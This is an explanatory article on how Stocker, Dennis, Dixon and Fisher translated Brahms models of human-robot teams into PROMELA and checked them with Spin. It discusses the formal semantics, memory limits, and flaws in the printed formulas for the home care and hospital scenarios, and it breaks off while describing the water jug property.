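# Louise Dennis and the verification of Brahms models of human-robot teamwork

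## Brahms, model checking and the problem as it stood before 2011

Brahms is a computer language for describing how people, robots and software agents work over hours or days. Running a Brahms model simulates a single run of a human-robot team and produces a timeline of who did what and when. On another run a nurse may take longer over a task, or a robot may be busy when somebody calls it, and a claim that the team is safe has to hold on all the runs the model allows. Between about 2011 and 2013 Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, worked with Richard Stocker, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher on a way to prove properties of such models. In *Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models* (2012), Stocker, Dennis and colleagues showed how to translate Brahms models into the input language of a model checker, a program that searches every state a model can reach. They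 tried the method on a robot helper in the home.

### What a Brahms model contains

Brahms, short for Business Redesign Agent-based Holistic Modeling System, grew out of the study of ordinary workplaces. Development began at the telephone company NYNEX, continued at the Institute for Research on Learning, and has gone on at NASA's Ames Research Center since 1998. Clancey, Sachs and colleagues (1998), in *Brahms*, wanted to help businesses design computer systems that "respect how work actually gets done", and they counted reading mail and meeting colleagues over lunch as part of the work. Sierhuis, Clancey and Van Hoof (2007), in *Brahms*, say that most models of work are too abstract for that because they leave out interruptions, multi-tasking, informal talk and "off-task" behaviour. Maarten Sierhuis, who devised the language, also considered psychological models too detailed, since they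 follow single decisions by the millisecond. In *Multi-Agent Activity Modeling with the Brahms Environment*, he points out that building one for a day in the life of ten people would take far too long.

*Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Stocker, 2013), the doctoral thesis that came out of the project, gives the fullest account of Brahms as the Liverpool group used it. An agent in Brahms is anything that acts on its own view of the world, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. An object is something like a clock or a sensor. Both have attributes, such as a hunger level or a battery charge. A fact is an attribute's actual value in the simulated world, and a belief is the value an agent takes it to have. Objects react to facts, but agents act on beliefs, so an agent with a false belief keeps acting on it until something corrects it.

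Rules called workframes and thoughtframes define what a Brahms agent does. A workframe has a condition (its guard), a priority, and a list of activities and belief updates to carry out when the guard holds. A thoughtframe contains only belief updates and takes no simulated time. For example, an agent that believes it is raining and that it is going out can use a thoughtframe to conclude that it needs a coat. At each time step, an agent runs its applicable thoughtframes first, then the workframe with the highest priority. A higher-priority workframe can suspend the current one, which the agent later resumes from where it stopped.

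The activities inside a workframe are mostly of three types:

- A primitive activity does nothing except use up time. An activity named "dig hole" with a duration of 400 leaves the simulated ground as it was, and the modeller has to add an update that records the hole.
- A move activity changes an agent's location. Brahms works out the duration from a map of places and distances. Agents at the old location lose their belief about where the mover is, and agents at the new one notice the arrival.
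- A communication activity copies beliefs from one agent to another. An agent can pass on only beliefs that it already holds.

A detectable is part of a workframe and operates only while that workframe is active. When a specified fact becomes true, the detectable adds it to the agent's beliefs and then applies one of four instructions. "Abort" drops everything left in the workframe. "Complete" drops the remaining activities but still makes the belief updates. "Impasse" suspends the workframe until the condition no longer holds, and "continue" lets the workframe carry on.

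Brahms has no special construct for joint activity. If three agents are to lift a heavy object, the modeller must line up their guards and detectables so that all three start and finish at the same time. Stocker accepts this limit and focuses on teamwork somewhere between that of two cleaners who sweep different branches of the same company and never meet, and that of a football team, whose joint plans change from moment to moment.

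### A student who eats

The standard teaching example for Brahms is a hungry student. The *Tutorials* from Ejenta, the company that now hosts the Brahms documentation, build up a day in the life of Berkeley students who study, grow hungrier, fetch cash and choose a restaurant. Stocker uses one small part of this example, a repeatable workframe for eating, which starts when the student, Alex, believes that his hunger exceeds 10. Eating takes some time, and then a belief update lowers his hunger by 3. The workframe also contains a detectable for thirst above 10, with the instruction "impasse".

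Suppose Alex begins with a hunger of 15. The guard holds, so he eats, and his hunger drops to 12. That is still above 10, so he eats again and his hunger drops to 9. The guard now fails and he stops. Suppose instead that his thirst climbs to 11 halfway through the second meal. The detectable makes him believe that he is thirsty and suspends the workframe. His hunger stays at 12, since the update comes only after the eating. When his thirst is back at 10 or below, he finishes the meal and his hunger falls to 9.

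The update also carries two percentages, one for the chance that it changes the belief and one for the chance that it changes the fact. Stocker's code sets these to 100 and 0, so after two meals Alex believes that his hunger is 9, while the fact keeps its initial value. This hardly matters in a toy example, but it could matter a good deal in a model of a care robot, because checking what an agent believes is different from checking what is true.

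A Brahms model can have more than one run, partly because agents can make choices with set probabilities. If an agent decides to do something with a probability of 25%, the run can go two ways from that point, and ten independent choices of this kind give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible runs. Activities of variable duration add more, as do ties between workframes of equal priority, which Brahms breaks at random. This branching is called non-determinism, and each simulation follows only one of the possible runs.

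### Checking every run

Model checking treats the system as a finite graph. Each node is a state, here a complete record of beliefs, facts and clock readings at one moment, and each edge is a possible step from one state to the next. The checker exhaustively searches the graph from the initial states for a run that violates a given property. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample; otherwise, the property holds for the model.

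The property has to be exact, and for this the Liverpool group used linear temporal logic, a logic about sequences of states. Write M for a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and (M, i) ⊨ φ for "φ is true at position i of the run". The two main operators are □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"):

(M, i) ⊨ □φ if and only if (M, j) ⊨ φ for every j ≥ i

(M, i) ⊨ ◇φ if and only if (M, j) ⊨ φ for some j ≥ i

Both include the present moment. In a later paper on planetary rovers, Webster, Dennis and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, give the usual patterns: □¬bad for a safety property, which rules out something bad for good, and ◇good for a liveness property, which promises that something good will happen at some point. They also use an operator B for belief. With it, one could require the following of Alex:

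□(B_Alex(hunger > 10) ⇒ ◇ B_Alex(hunger ≤ 10))

The formula means that whenever Alex believes his hunger is above 10, he will believe, then or later, that it is 10 or less.

The eating model can violate this formula if the modeller lets thirst rise at random and forgets to write a workframe for drinking. On any run where thirst stays low, Alex eats his two meals and the formula holds, so somebody who watched a handful of such simulations would see nothing wrong. But if his thirst passes 10 during the first meal, the eating workframe goes into impasse, nothing in the model brings the thirst down, and Alex stays at 15 for good. A model checker would return this run, and the modeller could see from it which rule is missing.

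The group chose the model checker Spin, which has been publicly available since 1991 and which many people already knew and trusted. Its models are written in PROMELA, a language for describing processes that run concurrently. When a process has several options, Spin explores each one. To test a formula, Spin negates it and converts the negation into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly those infinite runs on which the original formula fails. It then runs the automaton in step with the model. The property holds if the automaton accepts no run of the model, and any run it does accept is a counterexample.

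In model checking, the number of states can outgrow the computer's memory, and Stocker names this as the weakness that did cause trouble. The operator ◇ sets no deadline, so a requirement such as "within one hour" needs a clock in the model for the formula to refer to. A checker also tests only the properties that someone has specified.

### The proposals of 2005 to 2009

The idea of applying these methods to Brahms came from people who worked on space missions. By the early 2000s NASA was planning for astronauts and robots to explore together, and Brahms had moved from describing such teams to helping run them. *The Mobile Agents Integrated Field Test*, by Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues, reports a two-week trial in April 2003 at the Mars Society's desert research station. The trial tested a Brahms-based system that linked a rover, spacesuits and a habitat.

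Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, then proposed to verify such teams by model checking. The six authors included Sierhuis and Willem Visser at NASA Ames, along with Michael Wooldridge and Rafael Bordini, who had worked with Fisher and Visser on checking software agents. They had reason to worry because the Remote Agent, software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, had deadlocked in flight, although the mission succeeded. In their example, a robot on Mars has orders to photograph panoramas at two locations, and an astronaut interrupts to ask for one at a third. The properties to check are whether the robot breaks off at once, photographs the right place, returns to the first job when told to, and eventually produces all three panoramas.

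There seemed to be two ways to model check Brahms models. The first was to translate them into AgentSpeak, a language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans. Bordini, Fisher and others could already check AgentSpeak programs by translating them for Spin or for Java Pathfinder, NASA's model checker for Java programs. Reusing those tools looked easier, but Brahms agents work through activities rather than goals, and the modeller might have to simplify Brahms to make it fit. The second was to translate Brahms directly into a model checker's input language, such as Spin's PROMELA. Fisher and colleagues called this a much larger task, since PROMELA has no built-in representation of beliefs. They also expected that some models would be too complex to check, and that describing the team and its surroundings accurately would remain a problem with either approach.

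Bordini, Fisher and Sierhuis (2009) restated the case for a robotics audience in the two-page paper *Formal verification of human-robot teamwork*. They aimed to analyse how reliable and effective a team is before deployment. According to Webster and colleagues, the three took the first approach and translated Brahms into Jason, an extension of AgentSpeak.

By then there was also a practical need for verification. Officers in the mission control centre of the International Space Station used to move files to and from the station by hand. NASA researchers modelled their work in Brahms and turned the model into OCAMS, software that does this automatically. Sierhuis reports that it had run around the clock since July 2008. In 2011 Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues wrote in *A Formal Semantics for Brahms* that the latest release would take over all the officers' routine tasks, about 80% of the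 workload. Each release needed complete retesting, and the system had grown so large that there was no longer time to test every case.

Nobody yet had an exact definition of Brahms to verify against. The only precise description was the program itself, and Dixon, in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, recalls that Brahms was proprietary and that the group had no access to the source code. The Liverpool researchers therefore had to write formal rules for the language before they could build a translator to PROMELA.

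Stocker did most of that work as a doctoral student supervised by Fisher, Dennis and Dixon, and Dixon also credits the tool to him. In his acknowledgements, Stocker credits Dennis with the technical know-how for implementing the tool and a gift for interpreting between him and Fisher when one couldn't follow the other. He writes that Dixon guided the structure of the formal rules, that Fisher explained the harder concepts and foresaw where possible approaches would lead, and that Sierhuis explained how Brahms behaves and helped shape the case studies.

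### People as rational agents

A proof about a team needs a description of what its human members may do. Stocker treats them as rational agents, meaning that they make their own choices in a way that others can explain. The argument is about people in structured roles, such as astronauts, nurses and search-and-rescue workers. They have procedures to follow, so a modeller can write down what they typically do. Stocker still wants the model to include people who take breaks, make errors, forget things and need more time on some days than on others. Brahms can express much of this. A modeller can represent a break as another workframe, and forgetting as a belief update that succeeds only some of the time.

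Stocker also considered AgentSpeak, Jason, 3APL and GOAL, and conceded that one could probably model people in any of these agent languages. Stocker chose Brahms because it was designed for that purpose and because NASA had used it to simulate human behaviour for more than ten years, and inferred from this record that it represents people well enough. The inference is rather weak, because long use shows that modellers found Brahms helpful but gives little evidence of how often real people do something the model leaves out.

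Stocker writes in the thesis that people can be unpredictable and irrational, so "there is no way to guarantee a model will ever represent a human" in a given situation. Stocker therefore proposes modelling only the actions typical of the scenario, assuming that people choose among them rationally, and checking whether the protocol works under those conditions.

This seems a fair reply, though it limits a proof more than a counterexample. A counterexample in which everybody behaves as expected reveals a problem with the protocol, whatever else people might do. A proof covers only the behaviour in the model, so if the modelled nurse can forget a message but never misread one, the proof doesn't rule out failures caused by misreading. The assumption is also more plausible for trained staff than for Bob, the man with dementia in the home care scenario, for whom somebody has to decide which lapses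 count as typical.

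## Giving Brahms a formal meaning and translating it for Spin, 2011 to 2013

The Liverpool group could start from NASA Ames Research Center's *Brahms Language Specification* (2009), which gives the grammar of every construct and explains in prose what each one does. Translating Brahms for a model checker requires more precision, because two people can read the prose and disagree about what happens when a detectable fires at the moment a more urgent workframe becomes available. The model checker will then explore whichever reading the programmer built in. An operational semantics removes this ambiguity by giving exact rules for how each step changes the state.

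The group had no access to the source code, so Stocker ran small simulations, watched how each construct affected the output, and wrote rules to match. He took doubtful points to Sierhuis and had help from Ron van Hoof, another creator of Brahms. He concedes that some of what Brahms does never shows in its output, so test runs alone could not have been enough. Stocker and colleagues presented an outline of the semantics at a workshop in Barcelona in July 2011. Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues set out all 41 rules in *A Formal Semantics for Brahms Technical Report*.

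### States and rules

Some of the rules govern the scheduler, the part of Brahms that keeps the clock, and the others govern the agents and objects. For the scheduler, the state of the system is a list of five items:

⟨Ags, agᵢ, B_ξ, F, T_ξ⟩

Ags is the set of all agents and agᵢ is the one under consideration. B_ξ holds the system's own beliefs, which are mainly the times at which the agents' activities will end. F is the set of facts, and T_ξ is the time on the global clock. The state of a single agent or object has nine items:

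⟨agᵢ, tf, wf, stage, B, F, Tᵢ, TF, WF⟩

Here tf and wf are the thoughtframe and workframe the agent is currently running, and TF and WF are the sets of all its thoughtframes and workframes. B is its set of beliefs, and Tᵢ is its own clock. The stage determines which group of rules can apply to the agent next.

In each cycle, an agent first runs thoughtframes until none of their guards holds, then compares the detectables of its current workframe with the facts, and finally either picks a workframe or continues the current one. Because this order is fixed, a newly detected fact can affect the choice of workframe immediately, but a thoughtframe that depends on the same fact has to wait for the next cycle.

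The rule for suspending work is a good example of how the semantics operates. It applies when an agent is partway through a workframe β and the guard of some other workframe W holds, with

priority(W) > priority(β) + 0.3

The rule stores a copy of β, with its remaining instructions and time, at priority(β) + 0.2. It leaves the agent with no current workframe, so that the agent can select W.

Modellers write priorities as whole numbers, and added fractions settle ties. Among workframes of equal priority, the current one comes first (+0.3), then suspended ones (+0.2), then those in impasse (+0.1), then those not yet started. In the worked example of Stocker and colleagues, the student Alex has 1,200 seconds of study left when he becomes hungry enough to go to a restaurant. Studying has priority 1, which rises to 1.3 while it is the current workframe. If going out has priority 2, Alex stops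 studying, and the saved copy of the study workframe waits at 1.2. Once he is free again, that copy outranks a new study session at priority 1, so he finishes the old session first.

### How the clock moves

The Brahms clock jumps from one event to the next. The scheduler collects the time dᵢ left on each agent i's current activity and advances the clock by the shortest, Δ = min(dᵢ), leaving each agent with dᵢ − Δ.

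Suppose a nurse, a robot and a doctor have activities with 5, 3 and 8 time units left. The clock advances by 3, which leaves 2, 0 and 5. The robot has finished, so it makes any belief updates that follow the activity and looks for more work. If it starts something that takes 4 units, the shortest remaining time is the nurse's 2, and the clock advances by 2, to 5.

| | Clock | Nurse | Robot | Doctor |
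|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| After the first advance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Robot starts a new activity | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| After the second advance | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

After each clock advance, every agent goes through its cycle, even if it is in the middle of an activity. If the robot's update at time 3 changes a fact that the nurse's workframe can detect, the nurse can stop the current activity immediately. Nothing in the model changes between advances, so the jumps lose no information, and the model checker avoids thousands of states that differ only in time. When every agent is idle, the scheduler sets the clock to −1 and the run ends.

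### The choice of route

The semantics did not settle how to get Brahms models into a model checker. One option, already under consideration in 2005, was to translate Brahms into an agent language that had a checker. Another was to use the Agent Infrastructure Layer, which Dennis had helped develop. This is a collection of Java classes for building interpreters of agent languages, and an extended version of Java Pathfinder can check the programs those interpreters run. The group could also store a Brahms model in its own data structures and write it out directly in a model checker's input language.

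Stocker chose the direct translation. Brahms fit poorly with goal-based agent languages, a problem anticipated in the 2005 proposal, and he thought checking through the Agent Infrastructure Layer was slow. He also rejected writing a new model checker, since users would then have had to trust the checker as well as the translation. Separate translators could convert the same Java data structures into input for several checkers, including ones that handle probabilities or knowledge, but the thesis includes only the translator for Spin.

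The objection about speed applied to one way of using Java Pathfinder. NASA's later tool used it differently and was faster than the Liverpool translator on the home care model.

### From Brahms code to PROMELA

Stocker first reduced the Brahms language. He left out composite activities, which a modeller can replace with simpler ones, and the creation of new agents during a run, which could have made the number of states explode. He also left out broadcasts, gestures and minimum durations.

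The translator's parser, built with ANTLR, reads the Brahms code and stores it in Java classes modelled on the tuples of the semantics. A Java program then generates the PROMELA code. Stocker and colleagues presented this translation in Toulouse in September 2012.

The last step, translating the rules into PROMELA, was hard because the language has no sets, stacks, strings or decimal numbers, and no procedures that return a value. Stocker therefore could not write the rules once and apply them to any agent. Instead, the translator writes a separate copy of the rules for each agent and object, with the names and numbers filled in. Each copy runs as its own process, and another process acts as the scheduler. The translator also multiplies the fractions in the suspension rule by ten to make them whole numbers, so a suspended workframe gains 2 instead of 0.2.

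A workframe becomes an array of integers. The first six entries hold such things as its number, its priority and whether its guard holds. The rest are its instructions, which the process takes from the top:

- A positive number is an activity with that much time left.
- Zero marks an activity that has finished.
- A negative number is the code for a belief update, a move or a communication.

When the process first reaches the code for a move, it places an ordinary activity lasting the travel time on top of that code. Once that time has passed, the code is on top again, and the process updates the agent's location.

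Beliefs are stored in arrays indexed by the agent they are about. In the home care model, the robot has an array for who has asked for food, with one entry each for the robot, the clock, Bob and the house. If the robot believes that only Bob has asked, Bob's entry is true and the others are false. Facts are stored in arrays of the same shape, and one agent communicates with another by writing directly into the other's array. The layout is simple but wasteful, because every agent stores a belief about every attribute of every person and thing, including whether the clock has asked for food. A single state of the home care model took up 18,144 bytes.

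Spin normally lets processes interleave in any order, so three agents with ten independent steps each can pass through 11³ = 1,331 combinations of positions, compared with 31 if they run one after another. The translator avoids most of these combinations with a global variable called "turn", which holds the name of the only process allowed to run. For example, the scheduler sets "turn" to the robot, and the robot's process runs until it has an activity to wait for. Control then returns to the scheduler, which moves on to the next agent.

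This simplification is reasonable, since the shared clock already keeps the agents in step, and Dixon states that the order in which they execute doesn't affect the outcome. There may be an exception when two agents write different values to the same fact at the same moment, because under a fixed order the same agent's value always overwrites the other's.

For the final step, users had to write each property by hand as a "never claim", Spin's notation for runs that must not occur. To do this, they needed to know how the translator had named each belief.

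### Is the translation faithful?

A Spin result is reliable evidence about a Brahms model only if the rules match Brahms and the PROMELA code matches the rules. The testing and the advice from Sierhuis support the first condition. NASA engineers who used Brahms regularly also reviewed and confirmed the final draft of the rules, then built their own implementation from it. That is good evidence, though a careful reader can still miss an error in 41 rules.

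Stocker checked the translator's code by running the same model in Brahms and in Spin, which can run a PROMELA model as a simulation, and comparing which beliefs and facts changed, and when. He began with agents that only set their initial beliefs and stopped, then added features one at a time, fixing the translator until the outputs agreed. For models with a few choice points, he set up Brahms simulations to produce every possible outcome. When the models grew too large for this, he checked a handful of runs and used them to judge whether the property ought to hold.

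He acknowledges that he did not prove the translation equivalent to Brahms, and says a proof would have taken considerable time. Trust in an exhaustive search of the larger models therefore depends partly on the kind of sampling that the search was meant to replace.

Translation errors are a greater risk when Spin reports that a property holds than when it reports a violation. If the translator introduces a fault that isn't in the Brahms model, Spin may report a violation, but the modeller can try to reproduce it in the Brahms simulator and find that it doesn't occur. If the translator loses a fault that is in the model, Spin reports that the property holds, and the modeller has no suspicious run to investigate.

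### Runs that Spin never explores

Even with a faultless translator, "every run" would mean every run of a simplified model. The most important simplification is that each activity has a single fixed duration, whereas Brahms accepts a minimum and a maximum. If a nurse needs between 10 and 20 minutes for a task and the modeller enters 15, Spin never checks the run in which the nurse takes 20 and arrives late at the next bed. The modeller can repeat the check with other values, or write several workframes of equal priority with different durations, which adds branching.

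The formal rules also leave out the probabilities on belief updates. An uncertain update can still make the model branch, but Spin treats a 1% chance and a 99% chance alike. This works for checking a safety property that must hold however unlikely the failure, but it can't show how often a patient will miss a dose.

The translator also departs from the formal rules for "forone", a construct that picks one agent or object matching a description. Under the rules the choice is random, but the PROMELA code takes the first match it finds. If two nurses are free, Spin therefore checks only the runs in which the one listed first answers the call. Stocker planned to correct this later.

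A less visible loss can come from deterministic wrappers, sections of PROMELA code that Spin compresses into a single state. Stocker used them to save memory. If a wrapper contains a choice, Spin picks one option and ignores the others. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and twice goes up or down by 1 can end at 2, 0 or −2. If a wrapper encloses the first choice and Spin picks "up", the counter can end only at 2 or 0, and Spin would wrongly confirm that it never goes below zero. Wrappers are harmless around pure bookkeeping, but the programmer has to keep real choices outside them.

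### Surplus states and the counting tests

Stocker needed the wrappers because the translated models were using up the computer's memory. Spin creates a new state for every line of code it executes, even one that only prints a message. A pass through the Brahms rules changes many loop counters, pointers and temporary variables, and each change creates a surplus state that contains no new information about the team.

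To measure the overhead, he had agents do nothing but count. With one agent and no choices, the number of states grew linearly, by about 540,000 for every additional 10,000 counts. That is about 54 states per count, compared with one for a bare counter.

He then gave the agent a second counter, which might or might not go up each time the first one did. Memory ran out at a count of 800. By then the two counters could have reached 321,201 different pairs of values, which a model checker can manage if each pair takes one small state. Stocker describes the growth as exponential, but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the count.

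Memory ran out much sooner with several agents. Five agents with optional counters reached the limit at a count of 5. Their counters can end in only 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, so the counts account for little of the memory used. The Brahms rules weren't the only cause, since a much simpler PROMELA model with a separate process for each agent also ran out of memory at about this point.

Checking was slow partly because each state was large. When Stocker split a count of 10,000 among more and more agents, the number of states fell but checking took longer, because each added agent had beliefs about all the others and they gained beliefs about it.

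Communication gave the most worrying result for a tool meant for teamwork. In the test, an object counted to 1,000 and reported each number to other agents. Reporting to one agent raised the number of states from 124,271 to 330,272, and sending separate messages to more than two agents exhausted the memory. Stocker could not explain this, since a message does little more than update a belief. When the reports were instead sent using "collectall", a construct that handles all matching agents at once, each further recipient added only two states.

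He then extended the wrappers to cover more of the bookkeeping. This cut the number of states by 25 to 33% in the counting tests, with the single counting agent dropping from 54 states per count to 38. In the hospital scenario, most checks needed about 25% fewer states, typically 172,190 instead of 230,864. In the home care scenario, the number changed by less than 1% for every property and rose slightly for three of them. Stocker's concluding chapter gives an improvement of 4% for home care, but his state counts don't support that figure, and he doesn't explain why the results for the two scenarios differed so much.

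Spin doesn't allow wrappers around jumps to another part of the code or around points where a process has to wait. To get around this, Stocker proposed putting all the agents into a single PROMELA process, which would never have to wait for another. He tried this on a small hand-written model, and five agents got to 10 before memory ran out.

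## The home care and hospital case studies, 2012 and 2013

The Liverpool group tried the translator on scenarios it had invented. In a 2012 conference paper, Stocker and colleagues present a robot helper in the home. In his 2013 thesis, Stocker describes the home scenario again, adds a larger one set in a hospital, and gives the properties and results for both. He kept the home scenario small and mostly deterministic so that he could compare Spin's results with what he expected. He designed the hospital scenario to find the tool's limits.

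### Bob's day

In the home care case study, Bob has dementia and lives with a helper robot in an "intelligent" house. A human care worker comes when they can't manage alone. The robot cooks, fetches drinks and medicine, clears the dishes and answers the door. The house tracks where Bob is, watches for fire and reminds him to flush the toilet. An agent named Environment decides whether and when a fire starts. A clock announces each hour and ends the run after 20 hours.

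Bob spends most of his time watching television. Thoughtframes raise his hunger and his need for the toilet over time, and when either passes a threshold, a higher-priority workframe interrupts his viewing. The robot and the house follow fixed procedures. Stocker wanted to see how well such procedures work in an emergency, so he made the fire the main source of non-determinism.

Bob may also forget to flush the toilet. The Brahms code in the thesis's appendix shows how this works, although it differs from the main text in places (its clock stops at hour 10, and Bob is called Alex). After using the toilet, Bob has two workframes with the same guard and priority, and either may run. In one, he flushes and then believes that the toilet is flushed. In the other, he acquires the same belief without flushing, and the fact doesn't change. The false belief leaves Bob no reason to go back, so the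 house has to detect that he has left without flushing and send him the correct belief. This triggers another workframe that takes him back to the toilet.

### The medication routine

The most elaborate procedure in the home is the one for Bob's medicine. It runs as follows:

1. At a set hour, the robot fetches the drug, puts it on Bob's tray and tells him that he has it.
2. Bob takes it or leaves it. In the printed code, this is again a tie between two workframes of equal priority, so Spin explores both.
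3. When the clock announces a new hour, a thoughtframe makes the robot believe that a check is due. The checking workframe can now start, provided that the robot also believes Bob still has the drug.
4. A detectable in this workframe looks at the fact. If Bob no longer has the drug, the robot updates its belief and aborts the check.
5. Otherwise the robot reminds Bob, adds one to its count of missed doses and waits for the next hour.
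6. Once the count reaches two, the robot notifies the house, and the house calls the care worker.
7. The care worker finishes the current job, travels to the house and rings the bell. The robot opens the door, and the care worker gives Bob the medicine, tells the robot and leaves.

Stocker assumes that Bob always accepts the drug from the care worker after refusing it twice from the robot. The robot also treats a missing drug as swallowed. That is safe in the model, because Bob has no other way to get rid of it, but a real patient might drop or hide a pill.

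The printed code also seems to allow a double dose. The robot counts each reminder as soon as it gives it, so it notifies the house within seconds of the second reminder, before Bob has had time to respond. If Bob then takes the drug, the care worker isn't informed and gives him another dose on arrival. Stocker's list has no property that forbids giving a dose twice, so a successful check of the whole list would not have revealed this possibility.

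### Eleven properties

Stocker wrote eleven properties for the home care scenario. Using B for belief, as before, the three about fire begin with F1:

□(fire ⇒ ◇ B_House(alarm sounding))

F1 requires that, if there is a fire, the house will at some point believe that the alarm is sounding. F2 requires the alarm to stop after Bob believes he has left the house. F3 requires the robot to alert Bob if the alarm is sounding and he doesn't believe he has left. None of these properties requires Bob to leave, and in the printed code the alarm gives him only a 50% chance of deciding to do so.

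T1 and T2 are about the toilet:

◇ B_Bob(on toilet)

□(B_Bob(on toilet) ⇒ ◇ flushed)

Stocker included T1 because T2 would hold trivially if Bob never went to the toilet. If "flushed" in T2 were Bob's belief rather than a fact, T2 would hold even on runs where he forgets to flush and nobody reminds him, because when he forgets, he believes he has flushed.

Two properties concern hunger. H1 requires that Bob never waits more than an hour for food he has asked for. The model has to measure the wait, so Stocker has Bob count the time, while noting that nobody would expect this of him in real life and that the count isn't part of the scenario. According to the durations in the printed code, the robot needs about 21 minutes to fetch, cook and deliver a meal, which leaves plenty of time for interruptions. H2 requires the robot to take the dishes to the dishwasher after Bob has eaten. Stocker assumes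 that the dishes are in the dishwasher whenever the robot is at the dishwasher.

The remaining four properties concern medicine. M2 says that Bob will eventually take a drug he has been slow to take, M3 that the house will learn of a missed dose, and M4 that the care worker will come within two hours of being called. M1 is a deliberately false statement, included to check that the tool doesn't approve everything:

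□¬B_Robot(reminded Bob) ∧ □¬B_Bob(medicine taken)

It says that the robot never reminds Bob and that Bob never takes his medicine.

Spin confirmed nine properties: F1 to F3, T1, T2, H1, H2, M2 and M3. The times ranged from 29.9 seconds for T1 to 848 seconds (about 14 minutes) for H1. Spin found a counterexample to M1 in 421 seconds. Finding one was an easy test for the tool, because almost every run violates M1. Either Bob takes the drug when the robot brings it, or the robot reminds him an hour later. A tool could find a counterexample to M1 and still miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

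Stocker checked M4 several times with different durations for the care worker's other duties, and it held as long as these took less than two hours. This is the most useful result for somebody planning a care service because it gives a specific limit on how long those duties can take.

The number is specific to this timetable. Each duty has one fixed length and the robot checks on Bob by the clock, so the call tends to reach the care worker at the same point in the working day. The model doesn't include a call that comes just after a long job has started. On the printed map, the care centre is 2,000 units from Bob's front door, or about 33 minutes away if each unit takes a second. A care worker who had just started a job of 1 hour 50 minutes would therefore arrive after about 2 hours 23 minutes, even though the job itself is under the limit.

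### Formulas that differ from their sentences

Stocker explains each property in English and then gives the formula. In several cases the two don't match, which matters because Spin checks only the formula. The clearest case is M3. In English, it says that if Bob has not taken his medicine, the house will believe that he has not. The printed formula is:

◇(a ⇒ b)

where a is the fact that Bob has not taken the medicine and b is the house's belief that he has not. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the formula holds on any run where Bob takes the medicine at some point, whatever the house believes. Suppose the robot called the care worker directly and never told the house. The care worker would come and give Bob the medicine, a would become false, and M3 would hold even though the house had learned nothing.

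The usual pattern for "whenever a, eventually b" would be □(a ⇒ ◇b), but here it would be too strong. Bob hasn't taken his medicine at the start of the day either, and if he takes it as soon as it arrives, nobody has any reason to tell the house about a missed dose. A better formula would start from the event that matters:

□(two missed reminders ⇒ ◇ B_House(medicine not taken))

H2 has a similar weakness. Its formula is □(a ⇒ ◇(a ⇒ b)), where a is the robot's belief that Bob's plate is empty and b is its belief that it is at the dishwasher. The formula holds if the robot merely stops believing that the plate is empty. This weakness probably does no harm here, because in the printed code the robot drops that belief only after it has reached the dishwasher, so the simpler □(a ⇒ ◇b) should hold whenever H2 does.

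The English version of M2 is that Bob will come to believe he has taken the drug, but the formula is that the robot will stop believing he has not. These beliefs can differ if Bob takes the drug and the robot is slow to notice.

M4 departs furthest from its sentence. The English says that if the care worker believes Bob has missed his medicine, then less than two hours will have passed since the call, and Bob will eventually take it. The formula is:

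□((a ⇒ □¬b) ∧ ◇c)

Here a is the care worker's belief that Bob has not taken the medicine, b is the house's belief that more than two hours have passed since the call, and c is the care worker's belief that they are at Bob's chair. So c is about arriving, and nothing in the formula requires Bob to take anything. The position of ◇c is a bigger problem. It stands outside the implication, so at every moment of every run, a visit must be in progress or still to come. A run where Bob takes his medicine without help, and nobody calls the care worker, would violate it. So would a run that continues after the care worker's last visit. Moving one bracket would bring the formula much closer to the sentence:

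□(a ⇒ (□¬b ∧ ◇c))

These mismatches may be slips in the printed thesis. Stocker wrote the properties for Spin by hand in a different notation, and the versions he ran may well have been correct. M4 should normally fail as printed, yet he reports that Spin verified it for shorter duties. But if Spin checked M3 as printed, the result is very little evidence that the house learns of a missed dose.

### A ward with five patients

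Stocker developed the hospital scenario with help from researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), who were working on devices for hospitals. The scenario has twelve agents: two nurses, a doctor, five patients, a robot and three "digital nurses". Each nurse and the doctor has a digital nurse, a software assistant that passes on messages and reminds its owner of duties. The scenario also has two objects, a clock and a patient monitor. Only one nurse looks after the patients at a time, while the other works elsewhere and covers the first nurse's break.

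In the home, agents mostly helped each other by sending requests. Turning a patient in bed takes both a nurse and the robot, and Stocker modelled this joint activity with two workframes and a flag. In the first workframe, the nurse goes to the bed, sets the flag to true, tells the robot which patient to turn, and waits. If the wait runs out, the workframe's last update sets the flag back to false. If the robot arrives in time, a detectable aborts the workframe before that update, so the flag stays true. The second workframe, in which the nurse turns the patient, can start only if the flag is true.

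A nurse who has waited in vain can try again, but the guard allows this only during hour 8. If the robot missed every attempt, the patient would keep waiting. P3 therefore requires that no patient due for turning waits more than an hour. The patients in the model track their own waiting time, which is another feature added for the check.

The emergency in this scenario is a heart attack. Only one patient is at risk, and he survives if and only if the doctor, the robot and a nurse all come to resuscitate him in time. This rule is medically crude, but Stocker chose it so that the patient's survival would show whether everybody had done their part. It gives a very simple safety property, P2, which requires that all five patients are always alive.

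Other properties look at the work behind that outcome. N2 requires at least one nurse to be on duty at all times, including during the break:

□(nurse one on duty ∨ nurse two on duty)

R2 is about a prescription that passes from the doctor to a digital nurse and then to the robot. For each patient, the robot must either have the same belief about the medication as the doctor or have no belief about it, which allows for a delay in learning of the prescription.

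DN2 requires the digital nurses to alert the nurse, the doctor and the robot within two minutes of a heart attack. Its printed formula lacks a ◇, so all three would have to know of the attack the moment it begins, before any message could reach them. Stocker reports that Spin verified DN2, so he almost certainly ran a different formula from the printed one. A misprint is therefore the more likely explanation for M4 too.

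### The water jugs

Spin eventually confirmed all eleven hospital properties, but R1 failed twice before it held. R1 concerns one of the robot's minor duties, which is to refill the patients' water jugs. A sensor reports when a jug is low, and an alarm sounds if the jug is still low an hour later. The property is that the alarm never sounds:

□¬alarm

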